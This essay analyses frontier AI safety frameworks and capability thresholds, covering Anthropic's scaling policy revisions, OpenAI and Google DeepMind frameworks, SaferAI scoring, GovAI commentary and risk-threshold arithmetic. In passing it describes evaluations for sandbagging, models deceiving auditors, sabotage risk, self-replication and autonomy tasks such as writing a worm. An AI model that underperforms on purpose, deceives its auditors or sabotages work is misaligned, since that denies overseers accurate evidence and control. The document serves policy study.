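Governments also wanted tests. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), cover models more powerful than any then available. The companies promised to give significant attention to how a model might lower the barriers to making or using biological, chemical and radiological weapons, how it might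 help people find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. They also promised to publish their safety evaluations as far as they responsibly could. The commitments name the harms and some of the routes to them, but they set no capability thresholds and don't say what should happen if a model reaches one.

Eight more companies made commitments on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). This brought the total to fifteen a week before the first framework appeared. In November the British government opened an institute for testing models, now called the AI Security Institute. METR lists the institute among its donors and partners, so public money has also supported evaluators outside the companies.

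Government demand is hard to treat as a separate force, though. Anthropic writes in its July post that it advocated for the White House commitments as well as joining them, and its *Red teaming and model evaluations* confirms that the company supported including red-teaming. Anthropic then presented its biology project in the context of those commitments, although most of the six months of work came before them.

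OpenAI's trial is the best evidence that a framework mattered, because the company presents the work as part of its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI published the trial less than two months after the framework, which was hardly enough time to commission the tasks, vet 100 people, run five-hour supervised sessions and have experts grade the answers. Staff had probably started the work while colleagues were still drafting the framework.

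The framework also explains why OpenAI invested in the study better than it explains the study's design. OpenAI justified the internet-only group on the grounds that earlier studies had shown that models could give dangerous information, but not that they made it easier to get. It named RAND's exercise as the only exception. The biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks. The evaluators chose their own threshold for concern, an accuracy score of 8 out of 10, and wrote that the field still needed research on how large an effect would matter.

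### Why the order of events cannot settle the cause

An expected policy can influence tests that are developed before it is adopted. Evaluators in 2023 had reason to expect rules about dangerous capabilities, and some of them were writing those rules.

Paul Christiano of ARC co-wrote the May 2023 paper with Shevlane and colleagues. In September, Anthropic credited him and METR with developing the idea of responsible scaling policies. By then, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude for autonomy. When announcing its policy, Anthropic (2023) also thanked METR for expertise that was "instrumental" in designing the evaluation procedures.

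The publication dates fit three explanations of how METR's replication tests relate to safety frameworks. METR may have built the tests partly because it already hoped that companies would adopt limits and would need a way to know when they had reached them, in which case the idea of a framework influenced the tests before anyone had published one. METR may equally have built the tests first and then looked for a way to make companies act on the results. Or the same worry about runaway AI may have led to both the tests and the idea of a framework.

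The evidence from biology is slightly better, because some of the people involved had less to do with drafting company policies. RAND chose a randomised comparison even though it had no model to release and no threshold to apply. Anthropic's red-teaming is less independent of its policy than it looks. The company published its post about the red-teaming only eight weeks before the policy, so it was very likely planning the policy while the experts were still at work.

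### Looking for an effect of the thresholds

If thresholds drove testing, the number of tests should have grown faster for dangers that had thresholds. The nine capabilities listed in the paper by Shevlane and colleagues allow a rough comparison, since the list is older than the frameworks. Several companies later set thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and AI development, but generally not for political strategy or long-range planning. Replication falls in between, since Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for it but OpenAI's current framework only lists it as a subject for research.

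*PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether models tend to use dangerous capabilities, describes cybersecurity, chemical security and biosecurity as commonly studied. It reports no well-established taxonomy for self-proliferation and introduces its own. This difference is roughly what one would expect if thresholds attracted effort. The White House commitments had covered all these dangers, including self-replication, so a government's mention of a danger was evidently not enough to build a field of study. But the difference may also exist because biology, chemistry and cybersecurity had established professions with their own laboratories, exercises and funding, while nobody had spent a career studying AI systems that copy themselves.

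The testing of persuasion suggests the opposite. Google DeepMind was testing models for manipulation by May 2023, yet its first framework had thresholds only for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also tested many models for persuasion, and for "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Evaluators can evidently stay interested in a danger for which most companies have no threshold, although the 2025 paper was itself an exercise in applying a risk framework.

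Even a strong correlation between thresholds and tests would be hard to interpret. OpenAI sets a threshold only where it can build or adopt a good measurement, so having a test is partly why it sets the threshold. A convincing comparison would also need figures for spending or staff in each domain, which companies do not normally publish.

More telling evidence is that organisations without frameworks ran such tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all did so before they had one. In 2024 Meta tested whether its Llama 3 models could help with cyberattacks, also before it published a framework. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven reports between September 2024 and November 2025. Three are on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, with no involvement by either company. Neither developer is among the twelve companies with policies in METR's survey. METR says it does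 this work to understand the models and to try out ways for outsiders to evaluate them.

A company can therefore test without a framework, but having one may still affect how much it tests. By autumn 2024 the three companies with the earliest frameworks were publishing much fuller results than Meta, and Amazon and xAI seemed to be publishing hardly any. Amazon had signed the White House commitments, so a public promise to test was not enough to produce comparable results. But a company whose leaders worry about catastrophe will tend both to pay for tests and to adopt a framework, so this comparison cannot separate the framework's effect from that of the leaders' concern.

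The best evidence that frameworks improved testing would be a change in a threshold's wording followed by a change in the tests. Anthropic's biology work is a modest example. In July 2023 the company proposed comparing a model with a search engine. Its September policy was more specific about whom to study, saying that testing might involve people with about the same expertise as real attackers, split into groups with and without the model. Anthropic later ran small studies of this kind. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices some uplift, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The policy may have helped turn a general comparison into a trial with suitable participants, but RAND was working on a similar design at about the same time without such a policy.

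Anthropic made a larger change in October 2024. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the new version as requiring stronger safeguards for weapons development and "autonomous R&D". The 2023 version had a threshold for autonomous replication. If the wording of a threshold determined the tests, evaluators should have moved from testing whether a model could spread and survive to testing whether it could do research. But two of the five sample tasks in the 2023 policy, retraining a small language model and adding a feature to web software, already tested skills that an AI researcher needs. Evaluators could have used those two tasks under either threshold, so their use in later tests would not show whether the new wording had any influence.

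## The view that the thresholds stayed too vague to shape tests

Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite also drew the more basic objection that its thresholds were now too vague for anyone to derive a test from. If that is right, it hardly matters whether the frameworks or the tests came first. A threshold that a company can interpret to fit almost any result gives its evaluators little idea of what to measure.

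SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, raised the objection that month. It argued that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions of the abilities it hoped to detect, and had given few concrete details about the tests. Outsiders would have to trust the company, because they had no figures to check. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 on its own rating scale.

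Anthropic describes the change in similar terms in its policy's changelog, but presents it as an improvement. The company stopped relying on "prespecified evaluations" and instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic also dropped a promised safety buffer, under which the tests were meant to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real danger.

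One critic on an online forum complained that employees would now design tests as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with strong reasons to release the model. Another reader replied that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its evaluations either, or required staff to design them before training. The critic withdrew that point but still thought the old trigger was more objective, because for autonomy it depended on whether a model passed half of a set of tasks.

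Anthropic could revise even that trigger after a model had met it. If a model passed the test before the stronger protections were ready, Anthropic promised to pause training and analyse the risk. It could then decide that the test had been too conservative, write a new one, update the policy and resume training.

### One threshold from 2023 to 2026

SaferAI's contrast between precise and vague thresholds fits the autonomy threshold much better than the weapons threshold, which never included a figure for how much help was too much. In September 2023, Anthropic had a single misuse threshold, for models that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". By July 2026, it had separate thresholds for novel and non-novel weapons. The table compares the original wording with the later threshold for non-novel weapons.

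| | September 2023 | July 2026 | Effect on testability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Probably non-state attackers at first | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Better: evaluators know roughly whom to recruit |
| Help | A substantial increase in risk, through wider access to abilities, lower costs or new methods of attack | Significant help | Little change: neither version has a figure |
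| Compared with | Sources such as the search engines and textbooks of 2023 | Not stated in this row | Worse: evaluators must choose what the control group may use |
| Outcome | Deliberate catastrophic harm | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a chemical or biological weapon | Better: evaluators can break the path into steps |
| Severity | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Serious potential for catastrophic damages | Worse: the figures are gone |

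The loss of the baseline matters most when designing a trial. In 2023, Anthropic said that other companies' language models did not count towards the baseline, because a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. An evaluator could infer that the control group should have a search engine and textbooks but no chatbot. The 2026 row for non-novel weapons includes no such guidance.

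The changes also brought gains that are just as practical. "Non-state attackers" covers both a lone amateur and a well-funded terrorist group with trained chemists, and a trial suited to one would provide little evidence about the other. The later phrase, "basic technical backgrounds", excludes the chemists. Over three years, this threshold became clearer about whose abilities to test and on what kind of task, but less clear about the comparison and the size of the harm.

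Anthropic has also changed its thresholds for more advanced weapons work. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026, it reworded the threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 of its framework "to better track the threat model of concern".

Anthropic's threshold, as currently worded, depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design, verify, formulate and disseminate a new agent, where the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that there may be hundreds of these specialists.

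This wording helps a test designer because it identifies the stages where a team would now look for a specialist. She could give harmless versions of those problems to the model and some specialists, and compare their answers. But she would have to recruit from a few hundred people, and no safe test could cover the whole path from design to release. The threshold describes the feared event better than a general reference to state programmes, but it is still very hard to measure.

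### Less detail at other companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later study by SaferAI staff, scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. Two companies revised their frameworks during the study.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework mentioned scientific protocols with both peaceful and harmful uses, and a self-replicating agent, in its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 replaced these details with "uplift in reference scenarios", the phrase the company still uses. For cyberattacks, version 2.0 had two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, and version 3.0 had a single shared definition. Evaluators can build a test around a protocol or a benchmark, but they need access to a reference scenario before they can use it.

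Google DeepMind's evaluators presumably have the unpublished scenarios, so their instructions may be much clearer than the public wording. That wording is therefore only weak evidence about how the company designs its tests.

xAI is a more worrying case. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. xAI may have had good technical reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes it made to its framework.

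*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review published soon after the April 2025 rewrite, welcomes the clearer structure but finds two of the new thresholds hard to interpret. In biology, the reviewer cannot tell whether the "High" level means enabling 0.01% of novices or all novices to create a known threat.

The choice between those readings would change the test. A trial with a hundred volunteers would easily detect a model that enabled most novices to succeed. If the model enabled only one in ten thousand, the same trial would have about a 99% chance of producing no successes, although the danger could be real if enough people tried. To find an effect this rare, an evaluator would need a different design, perhaps one that measured progress on individual steps, and a way to estimate how those steps combine.

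The reviewer also calls OpenAI's cyber threshold "pretty vague". To reach the threshold, a model must automate attacks or the discovery of software flaws, so a model that only made human attackers far more productive might not reach it.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues adapted their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Companies could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. A promise that the company "may" do something earned less than one that it "will". Two researchers divided the criteria between them for the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency. The team published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

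Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

The group on risk analysis and evaluation matters most for test design because it covers thresholds. The median score in this group was 17%, and no company scored above 30%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI did better than most because it gave a measurable rate of progress in one of its thresholds for AI research.

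No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Without that, even if an outsider can tell that a model has crossed a threshold, it is impossible to check whether the threshold is in the right place.

Copying other companies would hardly help with risk analysis and evaluation. A company that adopted every best practice would have scored only about 30% in that area. It would have scored 75% in governance, because firms can borrow risk committees and audits from banking and other established industries. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed for risk analysis and evaluation may not exist yet. If so, much of the vagueness reflects missing science, and a company could not remove it just by writing more carefully.

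The study also contains some evidence against the critics. Anthropic scored 64% for its commitments on monitoring capabilities, with full marks for specifying how often it would test, and OpenAI scored 90% for its account of elicitation. The best frameworks therefore gave evaluators guidance on when to test a model and how thoroughly to elicit its capabilities, even though they did not specify which result would matter. However, seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for the frequency of testing.

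These scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they did. Stelling and colleagues deliberately left out system cards, which might describe a well-designed test in detail even where the company's framework is vague. SaferAI chose the criteria and weights, had already criticised Anthropic, and helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scored version of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, is no longer in force.

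Another problem with using the scores to judge tests is that the researchers credited a company for having a process, whether or not it was any good. They acknowledge that a company could score well for defining thresholds that were too high to catch a dangerous model.

### Clear rules, sound reasons and probabilities

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the graders. It treats a framework's clarity separately from its soundness. Under the transparency criterion, a framework should be precise enough that two readers would understand the company's promises the same way. It should also include details such as the pass and fail criteria for evaluations, so that outsiders could carry out the framework themselves, as scientists replicate an experiment.

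Credibility is a separate criterion. To score well, a company needs clear causal pathways connecting its threat models, thresholds and tests to an acceptable level of risk, preferably with empirical evidence for those pathways. A company that promised to act when a model scored 80% on a biology quiz might get a high grade for transparency but a very low one for credibility.

The rubric paper did not grade any real framework. It suggested that others do so through surveys of experts, audits, or Delphi studies, in which experts can revise their grades after discussing them. It also predicted that graders would disagree, because abstract criteria such as robustness are hard to measure objectively. The paper therefore gives critics criteria to apply, but no findings about how well the companies did.

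Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a different objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating probabilities. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would probably be catastrophic, but the paper gives their own views.

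They want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the chance that tests will miss a dangerous ability. They point out that NASA frequently publishes its estimated likelihood of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. Even a guess would help, in their view, because others could criticise it and the company could improve it.

Collman and colleagues also question whether the "minimal set of capabilities" on which Google DeepMind bases its thresholds always exists. Someone might engineer a pathogen using a model that has deep practical knowledge of biology, one that can learn any skill it needs, or one that is very good at planning and delegating. An evaluator who tests carefully for the first ability could miss the other two. More precise wording would not solve this problem, because the mistake is assuming that only one set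 of capabilities could lead to the harm.

Their review is partly out of date. It covers OpenAI's 2023 framework, and the company has since said that it treats the ability it finds in one round of testing as a minimum, which addresses part of their complaint that developers read test results too optimistically. They also expect a lot from numerical estimates. A published 2% chance of catastrophe would give the public a figure to debate, but an evaluator would still have to work out which laboratory step to test.

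IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of company policy with British government guidance, gives an example of such a figure, a 0.01 percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe because of AI. The figure is precise and directly concerns the harm. But it is a limit on risk, so testing a model could not by itself show whether the model had crossed it.

### What happened when the rules were precise

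Anthropic bases its reply to the charge of vagueness on its experience with exact rules. When it published the second version of its policy, it reported on its first year under the old one and listed four ways it had fallen short. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

Anthropic's 2023 policy listed five autonomy tasks as placeholders, among them writing a simple computer worm and setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal users' access keys. By the most recent round of testing, staff had replaced them with tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, which they considered a stronger measure of autonomy. On one reading of the policy, they should have updated the document first. Strict compliance would have meant either using tests they thought were worse or waiting for a formal amendment.

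The sixfold buffer Anthropic had promised failed for a different reason. In one domain, which the company did not name, staff had not explicitly designed their tests to establish the buffer. Anthropic explained that its staff lacked techniques to predict with confidence how much more training would bring a model to a dangerous level, so they had relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic staff also finished one round of testing three days after the three-month deadline, and used the extra time to improve their elicitation. Anthropic later wrote that the short interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, and it extended the interval to six months. This is rare direct evidence that a framework shaped testing, and here a precise rule made the tests worse.

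The last shortfall does not support the case for flexibility. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try a task several times and keeping its best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step, even though the 2023 policy had called for close to the best available techniques. A checklist would probably have caught the omission, and Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps systematically. The company concluded from its review that it needed both more flexible rules and better monitoring of its own compliance. But it was judging itself, and more flexible rules are easier for a company to satisfy.

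The autonomy threshold was the most precise in Anthropic's policy, and testers could check whether a model passed three of the five tasks. But IAPS found the 50% boundary "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk", and Anthropic largely came to agree. After a year, in October 2024, it demoted the threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. It explained that it had originally wanted to have some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and that it now believed a model with those abilities would not need the stronger safeguards.

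### When vagueness is a defect

A threshold is too vague when two competent evaluators could apply it to the same model and reach opposite verdicts. OpenAI's wording about novices and Anthropic's "significantly help" both have this problem. Unless someone turns these phrases into a pass mark before the results come in, people who want to release the model can decide afterwards that the help it gave was not significant.

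The framework itself need not give a numerical performance level. An evaluator can set one in the plan for a particular test and revise it as models and methods change. OpenAI's 2026 governance document provides for such levels. If outsiders could see the levels and the reasons for them, a loosely worded threshold would do much less harm.

Vagueness is more excusable when there is no evidence to support an exact figure. A reader who relied on the rigorous-sounding sixfold buffer would have been misled about what Anthropic could measure. An admission that the company could make only rough predictions was more informative.

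Precise thresholds go wrong when a company uses a proxy to define the danger. Anthropic called its autonomy tasks conservative warning signs, which was reasonable, since a warning can be useful even if it is often false. But it also defined the threshold as a 50% success rate on those tasks. Once the tasks looked too easy or out of date, the company had to rewrite its threshold as well as its test. It would have been safer to describe the ability it feared in words and use the score only as a reason to investigate.

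The critics are therefore more convincing about how test results are judged than about how tests are designed. An evaluator can use a threshold without numbers to decide whom to recruit, but not to decide whether a modest improvement among her volunteers should trigger new safeguards. Anthropic had the same difficulty with one of its thresholds for AI research, and admitted in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

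Outsiders can see when a company abandons a number, even an imperfect one, more easily than when it abandons a qualitative description. xAI's draft had stated its thresholds, so critics noticed when the company removed them, and Anthropic had to explain why it was giving up the sixfold buffer. Nobody outside Google DeepMind will know if it makes one of its unpublished reference scenarios less demanding.

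## The view that fixed capability thresholds are the wrong instrument

Clearer wording would help little if fixed thresholds are the wrong tool. On this view, a model's danger depends on who uses it, what it can access and which safeguards are working, so no capability level chosen in advance can settle whether a company should go ahead. Anthropic, which published the first thresholds, has moved a long way towards this position.

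### Anthropic's third version

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required the company to have a matching set of safeguards ready when a model passed a preset level of ability. Anthropic described the lower levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about stronger models.

Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning this design when it released version 3.0 on 24 February. Its models kept coming close to thresholds without clearly passing them, which left the company with a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company probably could not build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. A RAND report on protecting model weights describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the upper levels to be easy to meet,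 but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a high threshold, because passing it would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is the most serious objection to fixed thresholds, because it means that attaching heavy consequences to a measurement can bias the measurement. It also fits the pressure Karnofsky described feeling.

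Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps capability thresholds but gives them a smaller role. It lists four, for non-novel weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. For each, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations call for a strong argument that the danger is contained, because Anthropic cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations or safeguards will be enough. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

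The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, shows why ability alone may be the wrong thing to measure. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The first two conditions depend on how people use the model, so the same model could be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it once the company lets it help train its successor.

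Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as a sound argument. It would prefer that third parties, ultimately regulators, decide which arguments are adequate.

### What a Risk Report contains

Anthropic makes its own arguments in its Risk Reports. It has to explain how it chose its threat models, present the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, and describe the safeguards and how well they work. For each threat, it then judges how much risk remains after the safeguards and whether a model has crossed the relevant threshold. It gives an overall assessment, says whether the benefits justify the risks, and reports where its practice has departed from the previous report. The reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

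The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve it if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends in major part on the argument that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models already create.

Anthropic summarised an argument of this kind in a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Staff used the model heavily for coding, generating data and other autonomous work, so it had opportunities to do damage. But Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about it. The company also had internal monitoring, security controls and audits that looked for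 dangerous goals. It concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

No single score decides this verdict, but evaluators can still test each premise separately, for example by checking whether the model can deceive its auditors. If it can, the audits are weaker evidence, and the whole argument is weaker even if every other result stays the same. This kind of reasoning does not fit naturally into a series of fixed capability thresholds.

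The August 2026 report better shows how the method is applied when findings are unfavorable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of it on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a 186-page document covering four threat models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revised its February verdict on non-novel weapons for the worse. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains, the company had discovered that for eleven months its biological weapons filters had not covered exchanges with contractors.

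A capability test would have missed this problem because the fault was in a safeguard, and the model's abilities had not changed. Anthropic revealed the risk, which capability thresholds leave out, because it had to assess its safeguards and correct earlier reports. The episode also shows how fragile a safety argument based on safeguards can be. In February, Anthropic's case relied partly on filters with a large gap, and outside readers of that report had no way of knowing.

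Anthropic also had to deal with failing tests in the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased internal model, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer register increases in capability. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". Under a fixed threshold, the failing tests would probably have led to a verdict of "cannot rule out", followed by safeguards. With a rating in words, it is unclear how much evidence the company can lose before it must change the rating.

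METR (2026) reviewed one of these arguments, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, with access to some unpublished material. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion and criticised the rigour of the overall argument. The review shows that a competent outsider can check a published argument and find it weak, which is difficult when a company releases only its conclusion, although METR could not make Anthropic change the conclusion.

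### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They compare three courses that Anthropic could have taken. It could have honoured its promise to pause when it lacked the required safeguards, though it believed this would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise in its policy but relied on a footnote that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent ones. That would have given it a reason to argue that its models added only a little risk, even when they added a lot. The third course was to drop the promise and explain why, which Williams and Freund think was the best option.

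They also welcome the Risk Reports, because they know of no other frontier company that explains in a structured way why it went ahead. They especially value the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer sees them. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any clearly better ones that a competitor introduces at similar cost.

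However, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that pauses sends a costly signal that it takes a danger seriously. They expect a much weaker public reaction than to a pause if the company instead publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the looser commitments without the new reports.

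The objection most relevant to testing is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not properly assess the report's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable once it crosses the threshold for automated research, which is a very high bar, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. The company replies that there are no well-established organisations to carry out such reviews. Williams and Freund answer that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

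Anthropic has since partly addressed this objection. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. If Anthropic carries this out, outsiders could check the tests as well as the published argument, though they would still have no power to stop a release.

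The new approach has mixed effects on test design. Evaluators may find it easier to report an alarming result if they know it will not automatically halt the company. But the company also has less reason to pay for an expensive trial, because it can go ahead whatever the result. Anthropic has promised to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and readers can judge only from the quality of later reports whether that promise adequately replaces the old pressure to run such trials.

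### Scenarios in place of abilities

Another alternative keeps fixed thresholds but bases them on scenarios that end in an intolerable outcome. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites Meta's February 2025 framework as its example of these outcome-based thresholds.

Suppose the outcome is an attack that shuts down a whole region's hospitals. The scenario might begin with a criminal group that has a stolen password and end with encrypted patient records in forty hospitals. Evaluators could build a copy of a hospital network and test how far people with similar skills to the group's likely members get with the model's help. They would not have to decide beforehand whether the crucial ability is finding software flaws, writing convincing emails or planning.

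This partly answers the complaint by Collman and colleagues that several different sets of abilities can lead to the same harm. A scenario can also outlast a list of abilities. The Forum calls such scenarios durable because the feared event stays the same even as the ways models could contribute to it change. The Forum adds that the approach suits abilities with both good and bad uses, since skill at finding software flaws is dangerous only as part of an attack.

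Thresholds based on outcomes may be only modestly better in practice than a good capability threshold. Google DeepMind calls its "uplift in reference scenarios" a capability level, but it also requires evaluators to start from a scenario. A developer that tests only against its list of outcomes will also miss any intolerable event it did not anticipate.

### From a test score to expected harm

Risk thresholds limit the estimated harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. To apply such a rule, an analyst has to turn test results into a probability.

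In a hypothetical trial with a harmless microbe, 10 of 100 volunteers succeed with only the internet and 20 of 100 succeed with a model. Two analysts assume that real attackers would benefit in the same proportion, so each doubles their estimate of the share of attackers who can make a biological agent. They disagree about how many people try and how hard it is to release the agent.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
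|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 10 | 1 |
| Share who get the materials | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those who make the agent, without the model | 2% | 2% |
| Share of those who make the agent, with the model | 4% | 4% |
| Share of those who release it effectively | 10% | 1% |
| Deaths in a successful attack | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected attacks a year, without and with the model | 0.006 and 0.012 | 0.00006 and 0.00012 |
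| Extra expected deaths a year because of the model | 60 | 0.6 |

Each analyst multiplies the number of attempts by the three shares to get the expected number of attacks, then multiplies that by the deaths per attack to get the expected deaths. Analyst A finds that the model raises the yearly chance of an attack by about 0.6 percentage points, while Analyst B finds a rise of 0.006 points. Under IAPS's example limit of 0.01 points, A would stop the release and B would allow it, although both used the same trial.

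With a hundred people in each group, the trial's finding of a doubling is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with anything from no effect to a fourfold increase. On A's other assumptions, the extra deaths could be between zero and about 180 a year. Testing more volunteers would narrow that range, but it would not reduce the hundredfold disagreement between the two analysts, which comes entirely from estimates that no test of the model can supply.

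Working backwards from the limit is just as awkward. On A's assumptions, a model stays within the 0.01-point limit only if it raises the success rate at making the agent by less than 2% of its previous value. Evaluators would need roughly half a million volunteers in each group of the trial to detect such a small change reliably.

Such problems help explain why Koessler and colleagues did not recommend that companies base decisions directly on risk estimates. They advised companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They wrote that risk thresholds should play a more direct part if risk estimates became more reliable. Their proposal would give capability thresholds the justification that critics find missing, without requiring anyone to measure the risk precisely.

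Researchers have begun to make the guesses more systematic. In a 2025 pilot study, staff of SaferAI and colleagues gave experts models' results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and asked them to estimate the probabilities of steps in a cyberattack. The estimates are still opinions, but outsiders can see which step each one concerns and dispute it, which they can't do when a company publishes only the word "low".

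The Forum wants many parties to help decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that sets its own limit is choosing how much danger other people should bear.

### A limit on general capability

OpenAI's leaders have proposed an alternative that doesn't use threat models to measure capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. All leading developers would share the limits, so that a cautious company would not fall behind. OpenAI says its own pause in training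 and testing in September came "at a real competitive cost".

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. To measure perplexity, researchers give the model new text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and change the sign:

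log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. Perplexity is e raised to this power. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call the logarithm of perplexity cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss.

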